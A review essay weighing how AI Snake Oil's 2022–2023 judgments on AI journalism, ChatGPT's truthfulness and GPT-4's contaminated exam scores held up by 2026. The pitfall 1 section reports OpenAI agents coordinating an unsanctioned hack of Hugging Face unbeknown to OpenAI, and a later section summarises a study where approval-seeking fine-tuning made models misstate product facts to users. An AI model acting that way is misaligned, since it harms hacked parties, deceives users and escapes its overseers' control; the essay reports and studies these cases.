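# AI Snake Oil's early judgments of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023, and how they held up

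## The newsletter and its eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism, September 2022

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, started the newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2022 to sort out which claims about artificial intelligence are credible. The name comes from "How to recognize AI snake oil", a talk Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019. He argued that companies were selling software to predict outcomes such as a job applicant's future performance, that these predictions barely worked, and that the products seemed credible because of real progress in other areas, such as image recognition. A book, also called *AI Snake Oil*, came out in September 2024. A year later the pair renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after an essay they had published that spring. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained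 that they were shifting their focus from AI's present-day and near-term effects to the medium term.

Much of what the newsletter published in its first year was about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write text or code. This first and longest stage of training is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is later, cheaper training that shapes how the model responds, for instance so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a fine-tuned LLM with a chat interface. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests.

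Later events can fairly test some statements about AI but not others. "Chatbots are clumsy" describes chatbots at the time it was written, so a better chatbot two years later doesn't make it false. "Chatbots will stay clumsy" is a forecast, which the better chatbot disproves. "Ask an outsider before you print what a company tells you about its chatbot" is advice, which should be judged by whether people still make the mistake and whether the rule would help them avoid it. Good advice can come with an example that later looks badly wrong, and a forecast can come true even though its author had no grounds for it.

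Each claim receives one of four verdicts. It *held up* if events through December 2026 support it or, for advice, if it still guards against a real error. It was *right then but since overtaken* if it fitted the systems of its day but no longer fits. It was *wrong* if it was false when published or if events went against the forecast. It was *not a testable forecast* if no event could contradict it.

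### What the checklist contains

The newsletter post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, subtitled "A checklist for avoiding hype", reports an analysis of over 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorts their recurring faults into four groups.

| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed human-AI comparison | 1. Attributing agency to AI; 2. Suggestive imagery (robots, mostly); 3. Comparison with human intelligence; 4. Comparison with human skills |
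| Hyperbolic, incorrect, or non-falsifiable claims | 5. Hyperbole; 6. Uncritical comparison with historical transformations; 7. Unjustified claims about future progress; 8. False claims about progress; 9. Incorrect claims about what a study reports; 10. Deep-sounding terms for banal actions |
| Uncritically platforming those with self-interest | 11. Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral; 12. Re-using PR terms |
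| Limitations not addressed | 13. No discussion of limitations; 14. Limitations de-emphasised; 15. A "skeptics" framing; 16. Downplaying human labour; 17. Performance numbers without caveats; 18. The fallacy of inscrutability |

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), a PDF dated 30 September 2022, matches each pitfall with an example from the press. Two of the examples come from Bloomberg and WIRED, which are not among the five outlets. Neither the post nor the PDF explains how the 50 stories were chosen or how many contained each fault. The checklist is therefore good evidence that reporters made these mistakes, but not of how often they made them. Kapoor and Narayanan are also inconsistent about frequency. They write in the post that there is "often" a gap between a study and the news report of it, but in the PDF they write "sometimes".

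Kapoor and Narayanan's fullest example is a 1,500-word New York Times feature from December 2019 about software that teaches and marks, mainly Bakpax, which graded homework from a photograph. They counted 19 issues in it. Almost all of the sourcing came from company spokespeople. The reporter wrote that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but Kapoor and Narayanan say it compared students' answers with correct answers that people had fed into it (pitfall 8). The reporter also wrote that studies showed such systems outdoing human tutors, but the study behind that sentence never mentions machine learning (pitfall 9). The phrases "read students' handwriting" and "auto-grade" matched the company's own website (pitfall 12). A line about online courses that "freed teachers from lecturing" left out the work of recording the lectures (pitfall 16). The article raised a privacy concern in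 passing and then let the developer settle it (pitfall 13).

Bakpax shut down in May 2022, which the authors call "hardly a surprise" given how many education start-ups fail. Companies with working products also fail, so the post's specific corrections are stronger evidence than the closure, and they would stand even if Bakpax had succeeded. This part of the post held up. The feature it criticized also made a forecast that aged well, that students would soon be able to converse with teaching software as they would with a teacher. Tutors built on LLMs arrived in 2023.

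### The pitfalls that bet on the future

Pitfall 1 is writing about AI systems as if they act without human supervision, or suggesting that they soon might. The example is a line from the Bakpax feature about AI starting to take over grading, and for Bakpax the complaint was fair. But the second part of the pitfall depends on a forecast, because implying that AI may soon act alone is a mistake only if it won't.

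By 2026, companies were running large numbers of AI agents, LLMs that carry out long tasks by using software tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face that July over an unsanctioned message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of it. The first clause of pitfall 1 was right in 2022 but no longer is. The second was wrong, unless four years is too long to count as "soon", and a reporter who followed it in 2022 would have left out something readers needed to hear. Guidance for journalists has since reversed on this point. CNTI's *AI literacy & communication* (2025), a research briefing from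 the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, includes AI's relative autonomy among the basic facts that the public should learn.

Pitfall 4 has aged similarly. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to stories that compare AI with human skill, on the grounds that AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings". That was true of most of the AI the press was covering in 2022, including homework graders and the medical-imaging tools in their CNN example. It was already overstated for LLMs, and it does not describe the general-purpose models of 2026.

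In pitfall 10, the authors object to using grand words for banal actions. One of their examples, borrowed from the linguist Emily Bender, is "the elemental act of next-word prediction". They write that such language hides how mundane the task is. The task is mundane, but pre-training consists of predicting text, and models turned out to learn an enormous amount from doing it at scale. The pitfall is fine as advice about purple prose, but it was wrong as a hint that nothing remarkable was going on.

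The example for pitfall 7, unjustified claims about future progress, has held up worst. It comes from a February 2021 New York Times article whose author acknowledged that chatbots were "clumsy and frustrating today" but predicted that they would "eventually become truly conversational", learn people's habits and even develop personalities. ChatGPT appeared two months after the checklist, and by 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about how common AI companions were.

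Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint narrowly holds up. They object to claims "made without evidence", and they never predicted that chatbots would stay clumsy, so they made no failed prediction. A reader in 2021 could not have told the Times's sentence about chatbots from the many equally confident claims in technology journalism that came to nothing. The rule held up as advice, though it can't be tested as a forecast. The choice of example is harder to defend. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an LLM that could already keep up a written exchange for a while, in June 2020. Evidence for the Times's sentence therefore existed, and the reporter's fault was leaving it out. Kapoor and Narayanan filed the claim under "mere speculation" without mentioning that there was a case for it.

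In a similar example under pitfall 6, the Financial Times had quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI might matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. The outcome is still unknown, and the claim can't be tested as a forecast because it gives no date or measure. Asking a reporter to press Altman on it seems reasonable whatever happens.

### Black boxes

Pitfall 18, calling AI a black box, fits oddly under "Limitations not addressed", because people who use the label usually mean it as a criticism. Kapoor and Narayanan call it "a category error". They worry that it shifts attention from developers' choices to the technology's inner workings and lets developers avoid responsibility. They cite a WIRED article arguing that nobody can understand how models with so many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) reason, so nobody can lawfully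 use them for things like credit scoring. They reply that the law concerns how a system treats people, which anyone can study from outside. That reply has held up, since one can find out whether a credit model discriminates by checking which applicants it rejects, without looking inside it.

They also reply that the WIRED author ignored research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. For LLMs, that research still promised more than it had delivered in 2022. One reader asked under the post whether "black box" might be a fair description of general-purpose LLMs, and many specialists would have said yes. The leading theory was that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, so a single neuron reveals almost nothing.

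In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the last-layer neurons in the image model behind much of the early work. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe the neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

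The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) disputes the optimistic reading in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step of reading a text to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is far more to explain at each step. Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

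On balance, research has moved towards Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and calling LLMs inscrutable is less defensible now than when they objected to it. Calling it a "category error" was still too strong, because how well people understand these systems is an empirical question, and in 2022 they did not understand LLMs very well. CNTI still listed "inscrutable" among AI's defining traits in 2025.

### The pitfalls that are plain advice

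Pitfall 11, on treating company people as neutral, has the most evidence behind it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media, led by J. Scott Brennen, in which nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This reliance on industry sources continued after the checklist was published, at least at the New York Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial tech. Experts from outside the industry typically appeared as sceptics or contrarians, which matches pitfall 15 almost word for word.

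More recent evidence is weaker. CNTI reviewed two dozen studies and warns that journalists may rely too heavily on sources with a financial interest, but adds that the findings are rarely conclusive and do not give a clear assessment of quality. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg coded 498 articles from 2025 by hand. They judged the headline and subheading positive in 47% of the articles and negative in 21%. The split was 54% to 11% in the trade press and a more balanced 38% to 34% in the national news media. Their impression was that executives and enthusiasts dominated the sourcing, but they did not code sources.

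Tone is a poor measure of hype, because a tool that works deserves a positive headline. The choice of topics is a better measure. A third of the Danish articles dealt with strategy and positioning, which mostly means what companies hoped to do, and only about 12% dealt with economy and operations. Vestergaard and colleagues ask whether the press covers ambitions more than documented results. Kapoor and Narayanan were asking a similar question in 2022, and their pitfall 11 held up.

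Nobody has done the equivalent counting for pitfalls 9 and 17. None of these studies compares news stories with the papers they cite or checks whether an accuracy figure is explained. The advice rests on examples, such as the Bloomberg story that reported "90% accuracy" for a crime-forecasting algorithm without explaining what the figure measured. The press supplied another example of pitfall 9 in July 2023, when it misread a paper on changes in GPT-4. Both rules are easy to follow and hard to dispute, so "held up" seems right, though the evidence is thinner than for pitfall 11.

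The clearest evidence that the checklist was taken up comes from people who train or study reporters. In July 2023 Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen wrote a follow-up guide for Columbia Journalism Review, *How to report better on artificial intelligence*. The Pulitzer Center, where two of the three were fellows, republished it. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, summarised the guide's advice as resisting hype, questioning the data and looking into companies' labour practices. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among researchers, cites the checklist. So does Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention*, an October 2024 piece that applies pitfall 7 to stories about AI "races". These citations and guides don't show that any editor changed a newsroom's rules.

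### Eighteen warnings in one direction

The main objection to the checklist is that all eighteen pitfalls are about exaggerating AI, not underestimating it. As worded, pitfalls 8 and 9 could also apply to a story that undersold a system or a study, but their examples are about overselling. The post's closing complaint, that talk of AI wiping out humanity overshadows present problems like bias, is also about exaggeration.

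Forecasters, at least, commonly undersold AI. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median guess of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had expected AI to score 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the score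 reached 94% that September.

One of Todd's results is particularly awkward for pitfall 11, the checklist's warning against trusting the leaders of AI companies. Their forecasts came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. This doesn't vindicate Bakpax's claims, because a start-up describing its own grader is making a different sort of claim from a laboratory head predicting the next two years of research, though both have something to sell. But a reporter who discounted everything the companies said would have done worse on capabilities than one who believed them and added a year. Cautious forecasters did better on economic effects. Todd had agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have moved GDP or employment much, and it hasn't.

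Kapoor and Narayanan can reasonably reply that they drew the list from errors they found in the press. Todd scored forecasters, not newspapers, over a period that began more than two years after the checklist. The 2018 British figures also fit the idea that the press's usual failing was industry-led enthusiasm. Some later coverage is more cautious, but a gloomy article can still exaggerate what AI can do. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stresses cautionary values about AI, though much of this reflects a general negativity in the region's journalism.

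The reply is incomplete, though, because the authors looked for hype and describe no step that would have turned up an overly dismissive article. The absence of such articles from their list is therefore weak evidence that the press didn't publish them. Kapoor took the same position in 2024, telling the Reynolds Journalism Institute that extrapolating from recent advances "could give a false sense of how quickly AI progress will continue". He was right that it could, but over the following two years the false sense mostly came from expecting too little progress, and none of the eighteen pitfalls would have alerted a reporter to that error.

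## ChatGPT as a "bullshit generator", December 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor published "ChatGPT is a bullshit generator" on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The post is still in the archive of AI as Normal Technology. Its title is harsher than its content. They called ChatGPT the best chatbot so far and spent about half the post on what LLMs were good for.

### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT "the greatest bullshitter ever". They were using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit, which they paraphrased as speech "intended to persuade without regard for the truth". A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to hide it. They based their judgment on how ChatGPT was trained. LLMs "are trained to produce plausible text, not true statements", they wrote, and OpenAI itself had acknowledged that training involved no source of truth. ChatGPT often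 gave excellent answers, but its wrong answers sounded just as good, so users couldn't spot them without already knowing the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor also tried some basic questions about information security and reported, without giving a count, that most of the answers were plausible but wrong.

Their better example was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Users posted thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers there. Because the answers were in the right style, experts had to vet each one, and the site banned ChatGPT answers within a week. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT "in its current form" was a bad idea for education or health questions.

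They thought LLMs could still be extremely useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program; fiction, where truth is irrelevant; and translation. They included translation because the web contains many pages in more than one language, and a model can apparently learn which texts correspond without labels.

Despite its title, the post also said that LLMs seemed to pick up "some capacity to discern truth" while learning to be convincing. When researchers asked an LLM to assess its own answers, it did far better than chance. Others were already trying to build this ability into chatbots, so the post called the accuracy problem "not necessarily hopeless".

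The description fits an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a 52-billion-parameter model questions on trivia, sentence completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. They then showed it several of its own answers and asked for the probability that a particular one was correct. The model was more accurate on the questions where it put that probability above 50% than on the full set. Larger models were better at judging their answers. But models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and a model trained to predict which trivia questions it could answer was badly calibrated on other subjects.

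So there was already evidence in 2022 that LLMs are not wholly indifferent to truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor told their readers about it. In January 2023, Narayanan repeated the bullshit argument without that caveat to journalist Julia Angwin in The Markup's *Decoding the Hype About AI*, and said that ChatGPT "has no way to know for sure" whether its statements are true.

### Why models still make things up

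Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech later gave a more exact account of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked whether a model would still produce falsehoods if every statement in its training text were true. They compared writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into true and false. Their imaginary sorting test is half true statements and half random false ones, and the model "accepts" any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They proved that

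rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after pre-training. The factor of two appears because false statements make up only half the test. The middle term is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

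A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones. Spelling follows patterns, so models can easily learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings, and spelling errors disappear as models improve. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

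Fine-tuning could in principle fix this by teaching the model to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, with 24% to the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong.

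This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, since OpenAI agrees that pre-training doesn't label statements as true or false. But labels wouldn't have been enough, because labeling one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, which requires only a fair sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found signs of that sense in language models before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT always sounded sure partly because of how developers evaluated models.

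News is a harder test than trivia because the facts change. In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of these were factual errors. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, including out-of-date information. Pacific Sun's *A Summary Judgement of Chatbots, Search Engine Overviews and Other BS* pairs the study with CNTI research from January 2026, in which habitual users regarded chatbots as "neutral" and kept trusting them despite frequent factual errors. The CNTI sample was small, but its findings illustrate the danger described in the 2022 post.

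The broadcasters' figures are also more than a year old, and assistants have improved since. In spring 2025, Narayanan still held something close to his original position. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation with Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies intelligence in humans and machines, he said courts had sanctioned many lawyers for filing briefs with invented citations. He said the lawyers hadn't realized that chatbots lack "a reliable repository of truth".

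By October 2026, his view had changed. He told a journalism conference that the picture of chatbots as next-word predictors was outdated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*). A chatbot is now a language model with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and run code. He said that errors common a year earlier had become rare and that the remaining problems were "gradually getting solved". He gave examples but no error rate. Still, a chatbot that looks something up before answering has a source of truth, even if it got none from pre-training.

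### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers also began training models on whether their answers were correct. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to rely on this method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of it in detail in January 2025. After pre-training, the model attempts problems that have ground truth, an independent standard for checking an answer. This can be a known solution in mathematics or a set of tests that code must pass. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program marks them on correctness, regardless of how persuasive they sound. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

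For these subjects, the statement that LLMs learn plausibility and not truth was right at the time but is now out of date. It remains more accurate for tasks that nobody can write an automatic check for. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

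The post's category of easily checked tasks therefore proved largely prescient, since Narayanan and Kapoor had picked out the property that best predicts where AI became strong. They didn't foresee that the decisive checking would be automatic and happen during training, on a scale no human user could match. They imagined a person checking each answer afterward, so their leading example was the modest one of helping programmers, especially novices, to debug. They were unsure that generating code would save any time over writing it by hand, and cited a finding that GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, produced insecure code 40% of the time. They didn't mention mathematics, where AI now writes proofs that software can verify line by line.

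The category held up, and the doubts about generating code were right at the time but no longer hold. In *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recorded in October 2024, Narayanan named coding as his most obvious use of generative AI. He had recently asked the chatbot Claude for a program that drew random clock faces, used it for ten minutes to teach his five-year-old to tell the time, and never opened it again. This illustrates the post's rule well, since anyone who can read a clock can see whether the program works.

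### Whether "bullshit" is the right word

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater gave the label its fullest defence in a 2024 journal article, "ChatGPT is bullshit", and restated it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They object to the word "hallucination". Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his eyesight, which normally shows him what is there, has gone wrong. They argue that an LLM is built to produce humanlike text, not to represent the world, so its output is bullshit even when it is true. They also worry that talk of hallucination makes a program seem like a mind and draws blame away from the people who build and use it.

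Frankfurt thought bullshit required more than indifference to truth. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he wrote of the bullshitter: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." It is hard to see how a program without intentions could attempt that. Hicks and his co-authors therefore distinguish hard bullshit, which misleads people about the speaker's motives, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Narayanan and Kapoor's paraphrase left out the attempt to deceive, and they mostly describe soft bullshit.

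Even the soft version depends on a doubtful premise. The three philosophers see little reason to connect an LLM's output with "any kind of internal representation". But two years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had given a reason when they found that something in their models distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The fact that LLMs produce text by predicting the next word doesn't settle much either, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, human speakers also produce one word at a time.

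In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure bullshit in language models. They treat the probability that a model assigns to a statement as its "effective belief", and reject the view of the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute correlation between that belief and the claim in the model's answer to the user. The index is near one when the two are unrelated, and near zero when they consistently agree or, as with a liar, consistently disagree.

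Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the model had private information showing that the product had the feature, that it didn't, or neither. They compared small Llama models before and after fine-tuning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| What Llama-3-8b's information showed | Told the user the feature was there, before | After |
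|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The models' statements to users depended far less on the facts, although the models' ability to identify those facts had not declined much.

This doesn't show that commercial chatbots behave this badly, because the models were small and were trained to please people in the moment. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of fine-tuning raised four forms of misleading language by only 8 to 10 percentage points each. People also barely agreed on which answers counted as bullshit, so the index is more convincing than the counts of empty rhetoric and weasel words.

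The result still poses a problem for the 2022 argument. Before the extra fine-tuning, the model's answers mostly matched the information it had, which is not how a bullshitter behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the indifference to truth to training models to produce plausible text, but here it came largely from training them to win approval. Developers can change the approval training without giving up on text prediction.

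### The forecasts

Near the end of the post, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was "far from obvious" that ordinary people would soon turn to chatbots day to day, whether for learning, search or conversation. They were expressing doubt rather than making a flat prediction, but they still told readers what to expect. All three uses became common.

The best data on the first two come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of users' messages by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, around a tenth of the world's adults. Roughly one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching. Almost a quarter were requests for information people would once have looked for with a search engine, up from 14% a year before. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, chatbot* describes student use of AI as "ubiquitous". Chatbots haven't replaced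 search engines, but some people now trust them as a final authority. Lichtenberg cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 10% of Americans already treated them as something like an oracle.

Conversation took the longest to catch on. Chatterji and colleagues classed only about 2% of messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. But Laine Perfas (2026) reported in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that social use was surging by November 2026. Doubting that ordinary people would soon use chatbots was wrong on all three counts.

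They also suspected that legitimate applications would "remain relatively circumscribed" unless "the accuracy of LLM responses can be improved". This forecast was not testable. Accuracy did improve, so nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. Hundreds of millions of people adopted chatbots while errors were still frequent, but that doesn't disprove a claim about "legitimate" applications, because a popular use can still be a bad idea. In reasoning that "even a 10% failure rate is too high" for many applications, though, they underestimated how many errors people would tolerate, or how often people would prefer a fallible answer to none.

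AI Snake Oil wrote that LLMs were "quite far" from producing whole novels because they could hold so little text at once. That was right then but is now outdated, as the leading models can take in more text than most novels contain. It also said that it saw no fundamental barrier to progress, which held up.

They also rejected claims that the web would soon "drown in an ocean of misinformation". The web did fill up with machine-written text. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* relays an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that AI-generated articles outnumbered human-written ones by late 2024. But most of this text is filler meant to attract clicks, not misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed that spammers were delighted with ChatGPT, so they were not denying that filler would spread.

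Prospect describes a deliberate fake, an AI-generated video that Donald Trump shared in October 2025, in which he flies a jet over protesters. It reached a huge audience because Trump posted it, and hardly anyone can have mistaken it for real footage. The evidence on misinformation is thin, since Graphite counted articles rather than falsehoods, but the available evidence suggests that the forecast held up.

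### How the authors' view changed

The post concluded that it was "too early to tell" whether chatbots would be transformative, and that predictions of transformation were overblown. Narayanan went further in The Markup a month later. He said society had adapted even to something as profound as the internet, search engines or smartphones, and added, "I don't think large language models are even on that scale."

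By April 2025 he and Kapoor had dropped that ranking. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that later gave the newsletter its name, listed electricity and the internet among its "normal" technologies. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution" and added that the 2025 essay had already acknowledged this. The 2022 checklist had warned reporters to treat such historical comparisons with care.

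The January 2023 judgement was wrong by his own later standard. He has changed his second claim that day, that people would adapt to the technology and that the sky wasn't falling, much less. In a 2026 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he and Kapoor argued that AI passing some threshold of capability would not cause mass layoffs. They now expect a very large change, but they think organizations and institutions will slow it down.

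Narayanan's view of chatbots has changed more. In *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that his snake-oil criticism largely doesn't apply to generative AI, and that he uses AI "heavily for learning", one of the everyday uses he had doubted. At the October conference he predicted that people would eventually take "virtually all" factual questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots, and put the wider shift about a decade away. In 2022 he and Kapoor had warned that replacing Google's information panels with an LLM could make misinformation much worse.

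Neither author appears to have said publicly how the December 2022 post has aged. Narayanan did return to Frankfurt's concept of bullshit in 2025, in the podcast episode *On Bullshit in AI*, hosted by Zakarin. In a summary of the episode, Zakarin mentions that chatbots often hallucinate, but applies the word "bullshit" to the people selling AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) advertised the episode with Narayanan's remark that software that predicts people's futures is only a little better than flipping a coin.

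## GPT-4's exam and programming scores, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It kept most details of the model secret, including its size, and advertised the model's results on exams written for people. The best known came from a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

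Narayanan and Kapoor responded that month in AI Snake Oil with *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, subtitled "the wrong answer to the wrong question". They argued that the answer might be wrong because OpenAI "may have tested on the training data", and that the question was wrong because human exams are a poor measure of how useful a model would be to a lawyer or a doctor, even if every exam question is new to it.

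Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated score is like the mark of a student who saw the exam in advance. The complaint about human exams concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A person who passes the bar exam has usually picked up other skills that lawyers need, so the score predicts something about their work, but a model might get the same score without those skills.

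### Ten old problems and ten new ones

The evidence for contamination came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and leaves the problems and contestants' solutions online. The programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on twenty of the site's easiest problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021.

Chance can't explain this. The number of ways to choose which ten of twenty problems a model solves is

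20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

If a problem's age made no difference, all of these arrangements would be equally likely, and only one of them puts every success among the older problems.

So the problems' age, or something associated with it, affected GPT-4's results. The recent problems might have been harder than the old ones despite their "easy" label, or written in a different style. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this well by testing GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It could "regularly solve" those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Difficulty could explain that only if the contest's easy problems became harder in the same month that GPT-4's training data ended. But Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how many problems they tried, so nobody can do the same calculation for their result.

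They also wrote that they could "definitively show" memorization. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access. This shows that GPT-4 remembered where the problem had appeared, but not that it remembered how to solve it.

A much larger test followed within months. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They reasoned that a model relying partly on memory should do better on problems mentioned often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only if those problems predate the cutoff. After allowing for difficulty, they found this pattern. For the older problems, each unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. For the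 newer ones, it made no difference, give or take about 1.4%. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so puzzles published after the cutoff.

Roberts and colleagues could not rule out a hidden factor that affects both a problem's exposure and GPT-4's success. They also found that GPT-4 did worse on harder problems in both periods, which suggests that it relied on some skill as well as memorization. The gap was smaller in a later model. *Perish or Flourish* (2026), a study of AI-written code, found that GPT-4o's success rate on Java tasks dropped from 52.0% before its cutoff to 32.8% after it, so the model still solved about a third of the unseen tasks. On Codeforces, though, the claim about GPT-4 held up.

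### Fifty characters at a time

OpenAI had already admitted that GPT-4 saw some of the exam questions during training. Its report lists the share for each exam, including 39% for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. OpenAI rescored each exam without those questions and used the lower of the two results. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed OpenAI's ability to find all the questions GPT-4 had seen.

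To check whether an exam question was in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI removed the question's spaces and symbols, picked three 50-character strings from it at random, and searched the training data for them. It discarded the question if any of the three appeared. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words. If the training data include a question in which Ann sells Bill a farm for $90,000, and the exam has the same question with Carol, Dan and $75,000, any string that includes a changed name or price will fail to match. In a short question, that may be every string. The post called the method "superficial and sloppy". OpenAI acknowledged in its report that small differences could hide a match.

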